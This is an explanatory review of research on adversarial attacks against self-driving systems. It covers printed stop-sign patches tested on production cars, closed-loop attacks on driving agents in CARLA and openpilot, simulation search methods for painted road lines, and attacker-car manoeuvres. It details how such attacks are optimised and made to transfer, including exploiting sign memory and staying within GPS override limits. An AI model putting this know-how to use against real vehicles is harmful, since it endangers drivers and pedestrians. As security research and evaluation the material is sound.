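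Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had more success with YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. Their attack tries to push the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes below the threshold at which the detector reports a sign. They varied the sign's size, position and perspective while optimizing the attack.

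An altered poster hid the sign from the detector in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The poster also worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector not used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The tests covered distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), and moving vehicles were left to future work.

By 2018, the sceptics' general argument had failed, because printed patterns could fool networks, including detectors, from many distances and angles. Part of their objection still held, since the patterns had to be conspicuous and were less effective outdoors or against a different model.

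### Signs in front of production cars

All these experiments used models whose code anyone can download. Carmakers don't publish theirs, so an attacker has to compute a pattern on a public model and hope that it also works on the car's. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer-security conference NDSS in 2025, tested whether such patterns work on four production cars. The four were from these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

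One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers chose three published attacks that hide signs, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt all three, and their versions performed about as well as the published ones or better on the original academic models. They used two public detectors to compute each attack's pattern, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type.

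They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park, three times per combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to respond to it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but none of the attacks hid a speed-limit sign from that car. In the original papers, the three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on academic models other than those used to compute them. These published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported success on an unnamed commercial one. One of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%.

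The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly due to the academic papers mostly counting frames in which a model misses the sign, while the car tests count whole approaches to the sign. The control was also an unaltered sign, which is a weaker comparison than a random pattern.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted the sales of all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that one model represents a whole brand.

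### How remembering a sign changes the result

The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

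To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. To make the car see a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose that the approach contains m such moments, and that the attack works at moment j with probability f_j. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five independent moments, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding at all five and about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

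Wang and colleagues applied this model to printed stop signs filmed at distances of up to 30 metres. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, tested with white-box access to YOLO v2, hid the sign almost always beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Their average success rate was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% once the researchers accounted for memory. The success rates of the other two attacks, each tested on its own target model, fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. On models other than those used to compute the patterns, the average success rate of all three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

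The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on real cars, but their own results make this uncertain. The only car they fooled did remember signs, and the only car that did not remember them resisted every attack. The formula also treats each moment as independent. If that were true, an attack that works fairly often should succeed in some runs and fail in others, but every combination succeeded either three times or not at all. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per combination, but it suggests that success depended mostly on whether a pattern transferred to a particular car's model.

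The attacks might also have succeeded more often at normal road speed than at the low speed tested. At 5 mph, a car has six times as long to register a sign as at 30 mph. Under the study's model, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would hide a sign from a car with memory in 66% of approaches with four such moments, but in only 8% of approaches with 24.

Wang and colleagues list two earlier studies that tested hiding or false-sign attacks on commercial systems, each on a single vehicle model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports success, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. Single-car tests can show that an attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how often one would work on a car chosen at random. The four-car study gives better evidence of that, although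 it tested only attacks that hide signs. Its model implies that attacks that create false signs should work more often than hiding attacks.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent physical tests have mostly returned to academic models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, from August 2026, describes a defence and tests it on a real 35 mph sign. The test used two printed bars, made with Eykholt and colleagues' method, that covered about 19% of the sign, and photographs taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four undefended classifiers, including two recent transformer designs, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the defence, they were right in 12.

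The researchers had computed the bars using other models, so the result suggests that a method from 2017 can still produce patterns that transfer to newer classifiers. But the test consisted of only 16 classifications of still photographs and didn't include a moving vehicle, a commercial system or a detector. A car travelling at 20 mph would cover the range of distances tested in less than half a second.

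*The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents patches that follow the edge of a sign and leave its number or arrow uncovered, which should make them less noticeable to drivers. The researchers had white-box access to the four academic sign-recognition networks they attacked, and they photographed printed samples outside the laboratory from various distances and angles. These tests cover only recognition models, so they don't show whether a production car would misread the sign.

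### How far the claim holds

Attacks on image classifiers transfer to the real world in the sense that they can still work when printed. If attackers know the model and optimise a pattern for many views, the printed pattern can fool the model in most photographs or video frames, including those from a moving car. Several groups have found this, and the results extend to detectors, though the patterns used against detectors are more conspicuous and succeed less often outdoors.

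Attacks that hide signs do not generally work on the sign recognition in production cars. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried failed, although two worked every time on one car. The test measured only what the car displayed, so it does not show whether a missed sign would change how a vehicle drives.

Most of the patterns tried on commercial sign readers failed, which lowers the standard for judging attacks on driving policies. High success rates on classifiers usually come from attacking a known model and counting the frames in which the attack works, while a trial on a real car tests a whole system, often one the attacker does not know well. So if most printed patterns failed to move a real car off its path, that alone would not show that driving policies are harder to attack than classifiers.

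## Why a driving policy may be harder to attack than a classifier

An attack on a classifier only has to change a label, but an attack on a driving policy has to change the policy's output enough, and for long enough, to move a heavy vehicle out of its lane or into an obstacle. Sceptics conclude that attacks found in simulation will rarely work on real driving systems, even though printed patterns can fool classifiers.

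### Who makes the argument

Lu and colleagues (2017), who were sceptical about adversarial road signs, argued that a car approaching an altered sign reads it correctly in most frames, so its controller "will make the right decision most of the time". *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds that, because the car is moving, a pattern that fools it in one frame "can fail in another frame, and the car can self-correct". *SoK* (2022), a survey of 63 studies of attacks on self-driving AI and defences against them, warns that a complex driving system with closed-loop control can compensate for a model's errors, so an attack with a high success rate on one model may have no meaningful effect on how the vehicle drives.

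Only Lu and colleagues offered this argument as reassurance. The survey uses it to call for more closed-loop tests, and the 2020 paper then presents a stronger attack.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

- The attack must work over many frames and from many viewpoints.
- The vehicle corrects its own deviations.
- Other modules and sensors can overrule the model.
- The attacker seldom knows the weights of the deployed model.

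Most of these obstacles also exist in a simulator. If a pattern made a complete driving agent leave its lane in a closed-loop simulation, it had already worked over many frames, despite the car's corrections and its other modules. The obstacles explain why such patterns are hard to find, but they explain a failure to transfer only if the real car differs from the simulated one, for example because it corrects more strongly or because the printed pattern has a weaker effect. Unknown weights are a more direct obstacle to transfer, because an outsider has to search for the pattern on a substitute model.

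### Many frames and viewpoints

The evidence that a driving policy may be harder to attack than a classifier comes mainly from object detectors whose output goes to a tracker. A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. In their 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues list thresholds of 5 and 6 frames from two open-source driving systems and 40 from a research tracker. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, independent of the other frames. The chance that it hides the object in 6 given frames in a row is 53%, but for 40 frames it is 1.5%. The survey cites an estimate that even a 98% success rate per frame may not be enough to affect tracking.

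The five attacks in the stop-sign study hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average and still never made the simulated car run the stop line. Wang and colleagues put this down partly to how the attacks' designers had chosen their training images. The designers had sampled the sign's size in the image evenly across a range, but an approaching car does not see all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D appears

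s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the sign grows slowly while it is far away and quickly when it is close, so the number of frames in which it has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s². The car sees the sign at about 50 pixels four times as often as at about 100.

Their improved attack, SysAdv, samples sizes in this proportion. It also ignores distances at which a missed detection makes no difference because the car is already too close to stop or the detector would not have found the sign anyway. Changing only the sampling produced stop-line violations in 20% of runs on average, and changing only the distance range produced them in 28%. Both changes together produced violations in about 70% of runs, with individual results between 10% and 100% depending on the attack and speed.

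The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², but about 36 if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, the car must detect the sign from farther away, at a distance where the attacks work well. One of the unimproved attacks then caused violations in 20% of runs with one open-source system's tracker settings and in 50% with the other's. An older attack, which uses a printed T-shirt pattern to hide a pedestrian, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs even before Wang and colleagues improved it, and in 82% afterwards.

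The premise holds for the older stop-sign attacks, but not for an attacker who models the car's whole approach to the sign. Wang and colleagues note that their attacks were white-box and that they tested driving only in simulation. They also attacked a detector inside a modular system. A learned policy that outputs a steering angle has no object record to erase, so the steering errors from an attack that works in only some frames may still accumulate.

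### How far steering corrections protect a car

A short calculation shows what self-correction can do. Suppose a pattern adds a constant 1° to the angle of the front wheels of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car's wheelbase L, the distance between its axles, is 2.7 metres. In the simplest model of a turning car, which ignores tyre slip, its sideways acceleration is

v² · tan(δ) / L = 15² · tan(1°) / 2.7 ≈ 1.45 m/s²

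If the car starts in the middle of its lane with 0.9 metres to spare, it uses up that margin in

√(2 · 0.9 / 1.45) ≈ 1.1 seconds

By then the vehicle has travelled about 17 metres. A pattern that works in only 70% of frames adds 0.7° on average, which delays the departure to about 1.3 seconds.

Now let the policy steer back by 2° for every metre the car is off-centre. If y is the cross-track error in metres, then

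steering = 1° − 2° · y

The two terms cancel at y = 0.5 metres, so a well-damped car settles half a metre off-centre and stays there, still in its lane, while the pattern is in view. Without damping, the car would swing out to a full metre before coming back.

More generally, a bias of b degrees and a correction of k degrees per metre leave the car b/k metres off-centre. In this example, the bias has to exceed 1.8° to take the car out of its lane, however long it lasts, whereas even a small bias would eventually do so without correction.

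Because of that threshold, feedback can make an attack fail completely on a real car even when the difference from simulation is small. Suppose a pattern produces a 2° bias in simulation, so the car heads for an offset of 1 metre and crosses the line. If the printed copy keeps 80% of its strength, the bias on the real car is 1.6°, and the car settles at 0.8 metres, inside the lane. Without feedback correction, the same loss of strength would only delay the departure from 0.79 to 0.88 seconds.

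All this assumes that the policy estimates the car's position correctly. A camera-based policy gets this estimate from the same images that contain the pattern. If the pattern makes the policy estimate that the car is still centred, the correction term 2° · y stays at zero and the car leaves its lane in 1.1 seconds, as before. If the pattern instead shifts the estimated lane centre by a metre, the controller steers the car to the wrong line and holds it there, even if the pattern adds no steering bias. A stronger correction moves the car to that line faster.

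In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues traced this kind of failure through openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran it in a simulator with an optimised patch on the road. Openpilot's model predicts the left and right lane lines, a confidence score for each, and a path. Its planner follows the middle of the lane when confidence in the lines is high and relies more on the predicted path when confidence is low. The patch bent the predicted lines and path to the left and lowered the confidence scores, so the planner relied mostly on the predicted path. That path led into the opposite lane, and the controller followed it.

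The car strayed by more than a metre. Its self-correction brought it back after it passed the patch, but too late to avoid an oncoming vehicle. When the researchers let the attack alter only 10% of the patch's pixels, the car wobbled but stayed in its lane. At 30% and 50%, it left the lane. The confidence scores dropped before the car began to deviate, so a system that monitored them might have had time to react.

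Distance control can fail in a similar way. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes simulated attacks that corrupted openpilot's data about the vehicle ahead. The car kept closing the gap when it should have braked. Within about 2 metres, openpilot no longer detected the other vehicle and accelerated into it. Even without an attack, openpilot crashed in one of the six scenarios, when the car ahead braked sharply on a curve, so its collisions under attack need to be compared with attack-free runs of the same scenario.

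Feedback generally seems to lower success rates. *KG-ASG* (2026), which concerns dangerous manoeuvres by other cars, notes that attacks usually succeed less often in closed-loop tests because the planner can brake, steer or change its timing. But attacks can still succeed often. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on Alpamayo, a driving model that produces reasoning along with a path. Attacks aimed at the path succeeded 72% of the time on version 1 and 48% on version 1.5.

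### When other modules overrule the model

Wong and colleagues tested this premise directly in November 2025 on TCP, NEAT and Rails, three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard. They chose a straight road and a right-hand turn in one of CARLA's towns, where all three agents drove without an infraction when not under attack.

They drove each agent through the chosen place several times and recorded its camera images. They then projected a candidate patch into those images and used the model's weights to optimise the patch's colours. For agents that predict waypoints, a stopping patch pulls the waypoints in towards the car, and a steering patch turns them towards an angle the attacker chooses. The steering patches were meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road, and to make it drive straight on at the turn.

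| Agent | Model's output | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch with the agent's rules disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | waypoints and commands | car stops | prediction changes, car stays in lane | car leaves lane |
| NEAT | waypoints | car stops | prediction changes, car stays in lane | car stays in lane |
| Rails | commands | car stops | not reported | not reported |

The stopping result has proper controls. TCP drove normally over the bare road, a patch of random noise and a patch optimised without accounting for CARLA's lighting. It stopped only for the patch optimised to account for lighting and camera resolution, and three repeats gave the same result.

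The steering patches changed the predictions of TCP's and NEAT's models but hardly changed the commands that reached the wheels. To find out why, Wong and colleagues bypassed the models and fed the agents a constant left-turn angle. The cars stayed in their lanes because both agents' GPS rules overrode the injected angle. With TCP's rules switched off, the patches caused a lane infraction.

NEAT stayed in its lane even without its rules, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its PID controller. But in their own test with the rules off, a constant injected angle got through the controller. The patch's effect on NEAT was therefore probably too weak or too unsteady to get through, and a stronger patch might have succeeded.

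This is good evidence that an agent can be safer than its model, but the experiment covered only two locations in a simulator. The patches were also large, with Wong and colleagues listing one of 4 m² for stopping and two of 6 m² for steering. Switching off CARLA's lighting on the patches made the attacks easier than they would be with printed patches. This makes the failed steering attacks stronger evidence and the successful stopping attacks weaker evidence. Rails would have been a useful comparison for steering because its model outputs commands directly, without waypoints.

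Wong and colleagues also did not design their patches around the rules. An attacker who knew the angle at which the GPS rule takes over could try to keep the waypoints just within it. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town, so in up to 70% they may not be enough. Earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite also found that GPS-based rules can cause errors in ordinary driving, which gives developers a reason to weaken or remove them.

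Making the car stop may be easier than changing its steering because the GPS rule checks the car's direction and not its speed. A stopped car also keeps the patch in view instead of driving past it. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a similar contrast for patches tested on recorded drives from NAVSIM. On one drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the planned path off the road or the wrong way. Across a larger set of drives, the rate at which a planner called DiffusionDrive came unsafely close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. NAVSIM scores the model's own planned path, so a rule like TCP's probably does not explain this contrast.

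A newer attack did steer TCP off its route. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put a screen on the back of a simulated car that drove about 12 metres ahead of the victim. They prepared patches for five steering angles, from 18° left to 18° right. A rear-facing camera tracked the victim, and the attacking car computed the steering change it wanted:

wanted change = −k₁ · (victim's distance from the attacker's route) − k₂ · (victim's heading error)

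It then displayed the patch that came closest. The attacker was using the same kind of feedback that keeps a car in its lane.

The attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two agents, TCP and SimLingo. Across both agents, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the victim's constant attempts to return to its own route, so self-correction hindered the attack but usually did not prevent it. These figures are raw success rates, not increases over a baseline without patches, so they do not separate the effect of the patches from any tendency to follow the car in front.

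The TCP result is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' finding. By their description, TCP's GPS rule should have pulled the car back towards its own route at each junction. The changing patches may have kept the waypoints within the rule's limit, or the two teams may have run TCP in different configurations. Running the screen attack with the rule on and then off would settle this.

Extra sensors may give less protection than rules do. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two CARLA agents that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They disturbed only the camera images, with blur, coloured stripes or ghost objects. The agents' driving scores fell by up to 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. A second sensor helps only if the agent relies on it when the camera is wrong,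 and a network that has learned to combine the two may not do so.

These attacks were much broader than a patch, because they changed the camera's images directly. The driving score is also the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, so a car that stops early scores close to zero. The drop in score therefore does not show that either agent steered out of its lane.

### Unknown weights

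Most published attacks assume knowledge of the target model that an outsider would rarely have. Of the 54 attack studies in the 2022 survey, 66.7% were white-box and 9.3% were black-box. The low success rate of printed patterns against production cars' sign recognition suggests that this knowledge matters. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also note that attacks computed on a substitute model weaken when the substitute differs from the target policy.

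Zeng and colleagues claim to get around this problem by attacking the Transformer, the network design behind most language models and a part of many recent driving models. They report that the resulting images also work against other models, and that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer. However, their method uses gradients from a Transformer to construct the images, so an attacker still needs the weights of at least one suitable model. The changes are also digital and faint, and printing and daylight are most likely to destroy faint changes.

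The premise that an attacker lacks access to the driving policy is weaker for some targets than for others. Anyone can download openpilot's model. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker who knows a car's make and model could obtain its weights, or a model that behaves similarly, but this may be optimistic for a commercial system. The premise is false when a manufacturer tests its own car, because the manufacturer has the weights and can run the same policy in the simulator and on the track.

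### Failed trials or few trials?

The 2022 survey suggests that researchers have hardly tried to transfer attacks on driving policies to real vehicles, not that they have often tried and failed. Of its 63 studies, 16 tested the effect on a whole driving system, and it lists only three that used a real vehicle. Four of the attacks targeted end-to-end driving models, the type of system at issue here, but none of these was tested on a real vehicle, so the survey's sample contains no failed vehicle trials for such models.

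Cost is one reason few studies test attacks on a whole driving system. The survey estimates that a suitable vehicle costs about $250,000, and testing also requires a site and risks a crash. By comparison, every study of attacks on drones tested the whole system. The shortage of whole-system driving tests has eased since 2022 but not ended. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the stop-sign result as a central reason to run closed-loop tests on hardware.

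The recorded failures are limited evidence that a driving policy is harder to attack than a classifier. Most of the printed patterns tried on production cars failed, but those trials tested sign recognition. Wong and colleagues' steering patches failed against a full driving agent, but only in simulation. Their result shows that such attacks can be hard to find, but not whether a successful one would transfer to a real vehicle. There may also be more failures than the record shows, since researchers have little incentive to publish an attack that did not work.

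A few failed trials on a real vehicle are weak evidence that attacks found in simulation rarely transfer. If half of them transferred, a team that tried three would still see all three fail one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten transfers, a team would need to try about 29 and see every one fail. Those trials would need to use different patterns, preferably at different places, because repeated runs over one pattern mostly measure the effect of that pattern.

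To tell the two readings apart, a team could start with patterns that took a complete simulated agent out of its lane, some of them by a wide margin. The team would fix the number of trials in advance, run each pattern and a random-pattern control on a real car with the same policy, and publish every result. A lift near zero across about thirty patterns would mean that attacks seldom transfer, at least for that car.

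If the team also recorded the policy's output, the commands sent to the wheels, and the cross-track error, it could see which premise explained a failed attack. If the output does not change, the print, the light or the camera probably weakened the pattern. If the output changes but the commands do not, another module has overruled the policy. If the commands change and the car settles off-centre but inside its lane, its own corrections have kept it there, and the attack might succeed with a slightly stronger pattern or a narrower lane.

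## How attacks on driving policies are found in simulation

A team that wants to run such a trial first has to find patterns worth printing. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, describe the search as a loop around a scene with adjustable parameters μ, such as the camera position or the weather:

1. Choose values for μ and build the scene.
2. Let the agent drive through it in closed loop.
3. Add up the agent's scores for each time step to get a total, Q(μ), which is low if it drove badly.
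4. Use Q(μ) to choose new values, and repeat.

An attack succeeds if Q(μ) falls to a chosen threshold or below. The loop treats both the agent and the simulator as black boxes.

Choices in this loop affect the chance that an attack transfers to a real vehicle. If μ describes paint on a road, a track crew can copy the result. If the score keeps rising as the car moves farther past the lane boundary, the search is less likely to settle on patterns that barely cause a failure. Hamdi and colleagues also train a network to generate many failing scenes instead of a single worst case. This could help because a crew might lay a line two degrees off, and the attack would probably still work if nearby settings also cause failures. They tested the method only in virtual environments, including CARLA.

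### Painted lines and Bayesian optimisation

Boloor and colleagues first swept their black lines through a grid of positions and angles, a method that needs many more runs as the pattern gains parameters. Their follow-up paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), gives the number of runs as 1,440 for two parallel lines. If each line can turn separately, the same resolution takes 12,960 runs. At 20 to 40 seconds a run, that is three to six days on one copy of the simulator, although the paper's own estimate is about 45 days.

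They therefore switched to Bayesian optimisation, which uses all the results so far to choose the next pattern. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried pattern and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The model assumes that similar patterns get similar scores. If the parameters of two patterns differ by a distance r, the assumed correlation between their scores is

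k = (1 + √5·r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) · exp(−√5·r/ℓ)

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The search then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement on the best score so far, y:

expected improvement = (m − y) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (m − y)/s

Here m is the predicted score, s is its standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the normal distribution. The first term favours patterns with high predicted scores, and the second favours patterns with uncertain predictions. Suppose the best score so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted score of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. Their expected improvements are about 0.54 and 0.76, so the search tries the second candidate.

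Boloor and colleagues tested 400 random patterns, then 600 chosen this way. They compared three scores, and the results differed greatly between them. The table shows how often the car entered the opposite lane in the 600 guided runs, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Score to maximise | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total steering towards one side | 81.8% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 24.5% (9.5%) |
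| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% (0%) | 76.2% (2.5%) | 40.2% (24.0%) |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% (0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) | 100% (95.2%) |

Searches scored by total steering, as in their first paper, found almost nothing on the straight road, because when a pattern pushed the car to one side, the policy steered back and the two movements cancelled out. Scoring the absolute change from a normal run avoids this cancellation, but it rewards the recovery as much as the swerve, so a search could settle on a pattern that only makes the car wobble.

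These percentages don't measure how often an attack would succeed on a new road. A guided search keeps trying patterns similar to its best ones, so many of the 600 runs probably used nearly identical patterns.

Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest activations back to the camera image to see why the lines worked. On a normal right turn, the network followed the double yellow line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. With the black lines on the road, its output was −0.18, close to the −0.24 it gave on an ordinary left turn, where it was responding to the kerb. They suspect that the network mistook the lines for a kerb. If so, whether the attack works on a real car depends on whether that car's policy makes the same mistake. A policy trained on real roads may be less likely to, because its training data probably included plenty of tyre marks.

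They also tried to send the car down a different road at a junction. They recorded the steering for the road they wanted, then searched for lines that would reproduce it. This worked for five of the six combinations of intended and actual route, but in at most 25.9% of attempts. Both papers tested the lines only in CARLA.

### Gradient search on recorded frames

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the simulator runs with gradient steps. (This is the paper, since retitled, that warned that a car can self-correct between frames.) CARLA can't supply the gradient of a steering command with respect to the paint on the road, so they approximated the camera's view by pasting coloured rectangles into recorded frames:

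new pixel = (1 − V) · recorded pixel + V · (C · paint colour + b)

V is 1 where a rectangle covers the pixel, 0 where none does, and a value in between at the edges. C and b convert the paint's colour into its appearance in that frame. A geometric transformation called a homography maps each pixel to the point it shows on the flat road. Together, these let the attacker compute how changing a rectangle's colour or shape would alter the policy's output.

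The method needs 61 simulator runs for each stretch of road. Three record clean drives, 36 use coloured dots to fit the mapping, and 22 show the whole canvas in a single colour. The search then takes 1,000 gradient steps without the simulator. The whole process took up to 2.5 hours, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation.

In exchange, the search becomes open-loop. Yang and colleagues approximate the missing feedback with their three clean drives, one following the policy's own commands, one adding random nudges to the left, and one adding random nudges to the right. To push the car left, the search combines the normal drive with the left-hand one, so the pattern has to keep working from positions the car would reach as it drifts. The frames still don't show how the car would respond to a particular pattern, so the researchers tested the finished patterns in closed loop in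 CARLA.

The tests used 40 stretches of road and scored the results with CARLA's penalty points: 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. With five rectangles, adding the two nudged drives raised the average penalty from 4.17 to 6.65, although the car's average deviation from its path rose only from 1.23 to 1.33. Using five or seven drives gave no consistent further gain. Off-centre views seem to matter, but a few are enough, at least for this policy.

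The gradient search's advantage over Bayesian optimisation grew with the number of parameters. For the shape of a single black rectangle (four parameters), the average penalties were 4.25 for the gradient search and 3.85 for Bayesian optimisation. For five coloured rectangles (35 parameters), they were 6.65 and 4.73. These figures compare two optimised patterns, so they don't show how much of the penalty random rectangles would have caused.

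Yang and colleagues also tested the patterns in weather they had not been optimised for. The five-rectangle patterns, designed for a clear noon, kept 88% of their penalty score under cloud, 79% in rain and 66% at sunset. This is some weak evidence that the attacks could transfer to real vehicles, but all the weather conditions were simulated with the same renderer and camera.

The method's attacks may transfer better to real vehicles if the clean frames come from a real drive. Yang and colleagues point out that this is possible, but they ran all their experiments in simulation. A team with the policy's weights could lay calibration marks on a real track, film it, and optimise a pattern for the camera and lighting used on that track. A search through a neurally rendered copy of the track would have a similar advantage.

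*DeepBillboard* (2018) applies a related idea to roadside billboards. The search includes prerecorded videos of abnormal driving to cover the views a misled car might have. The evaluation measures the steering error in each frame of real-world footage but doesn't use an autonomous vehicle, so it can't show whether a car would leave its lane.

### Attacks by another car's manoeuvres

An attacker can also drive in a way that makes the victim's car fail. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues present ACERO, a system that searches for such manoeuvres in CARLA. It targets openpilot and Autoware, an open-source system for more fully automated driving.

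For collisions, ACERO's score is

margin = (gap ÷ closing speed) − time the victim needs to react or stop

For lane departures, the score is the victim's distance from the area it must not enter. At each step, ACERO tries a range of throttle, brake and steering commands for the attacking car, rewinding the scene after each one. It keeps the command that reduces the score most, then concentrates on commands that shift the cars' relative position in the same direction as that command did.

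ACERO rejects commands that break any of seven constraints, because without limits the easiest solution would be to ram the victim. The attacking car must obey signals, stay on the correct side of the road, avoid every collision, and keep a safe distance when following or changing lanes. It also can't brake and accelerate at once or use more than 60% of its maximum throttle, braking or steering.

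ACERO found 341 safety violations in 7,000 tests (4.9%), 219 by openpilot and 122 by Autoware. About 73% of the violations ended in a collision. The researchers sorted the violations into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. For comparison, they ran unguided manoeuvres under the same constraints, which caused 16 violations in 700 tests (2.3%, although the paper gives 1.4%).

This comparison serves the same purpose as a random-pattern control. In tests with pedestrians and cyclists, violations were about as common with unguided manoeuvres as with guided ones. Autoware often failed to detect small moving objects whatever the attacking car did, so these were real failures, but the manoeuvres had not caused them.

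Many of the attacks were also fragile. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each group in 14 types of weather. On average, the openpilot attacks worked in 36.8% of the weather types and the Autoware attacks in 22.9%. When the researchers instead changed each driving command by a random error of up to 5%, about a quarter of the replays succeeded. Some of the others failed because the attacking car crashed or broke a constraint. Song and colleagues take these rates as a sign that a human driver could carry out the attacks, but they did not test a real vehicle. Most of the replays failed even in the simulator that had produced the attacks, which suggests that many could also fail in a physical trial.

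### What a manoeuvre needs in order to transfer

An attack that uses a manoeuvre depends less on exact pixels than one that uses a painted pattern. A car that cuts in is a large, familiar object, and a detector should recognise it in most light and through most lenses. In 13 of ACERO's 28 groups, the victim's sensors had lost sight of an obstacle or detected it too late. In one openpilot case, the attacking car hid a bend for about a second, and the victim drove straight into a wall. This failure depends mainly on the positions of the cars and the camera, which a track crew can reproduce.

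The appearance of a scene can still affect whether an attack works. One attack sent openpilot into a motorway barrier, but only on a wet, reflective road with the sun overhead. The attacking car moved into a patch of glare that hid it from openpilot's camera. Whether this would happen on a real road depends on how accurately CARLA renders puddles and how the real camera handles glare.

Vehicle dynamics and timing matter more for a manoeuvre than for a pattern. Suppose a car cuts in 6 metres ahead of the victim while travelling 8 m/s slower, and then holds its speed. With reaction delay t and braking rate a, the victim needs a gap of

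8t + 8²/(2a) metres

If the simulated victim reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 6.2 metres to stop, so it crashes. A real car with the same reaction time that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 5.6 metres and stops in time. But if the real car takes 0.3 seconds to react, it needs 6.4 metres and crashes. A team replaying such an attack would have to measure the victim's brakes and delays before drawing conclusions from the result.

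Pixels also matter less because one manoeuvre can defeat several different policies. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) searches for manoeuvres without running any driving policy. A generative model trained on real driving proposes paths for one of the other cars in a recorded traffic scene, and a simple vehicle model works out how that car would follow them. The score rewards paths that stay on the road and come close to the tested car without touching anything. The best paths go through several more rounds of small random changes.

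Xu and colleagues keep a scene only if the tested car could avoid a collision by following its recorded path. They then use a neural renderer to produce video from six cameras. To see whether the renderer alone causes failures, they re-render the unaltered recordings. The table shows how often each model's planned path led to a collision, averaged over the next three seconds.

| Driving model | Original recordings | Re-rendered recordings | Adversarial scenes |
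|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

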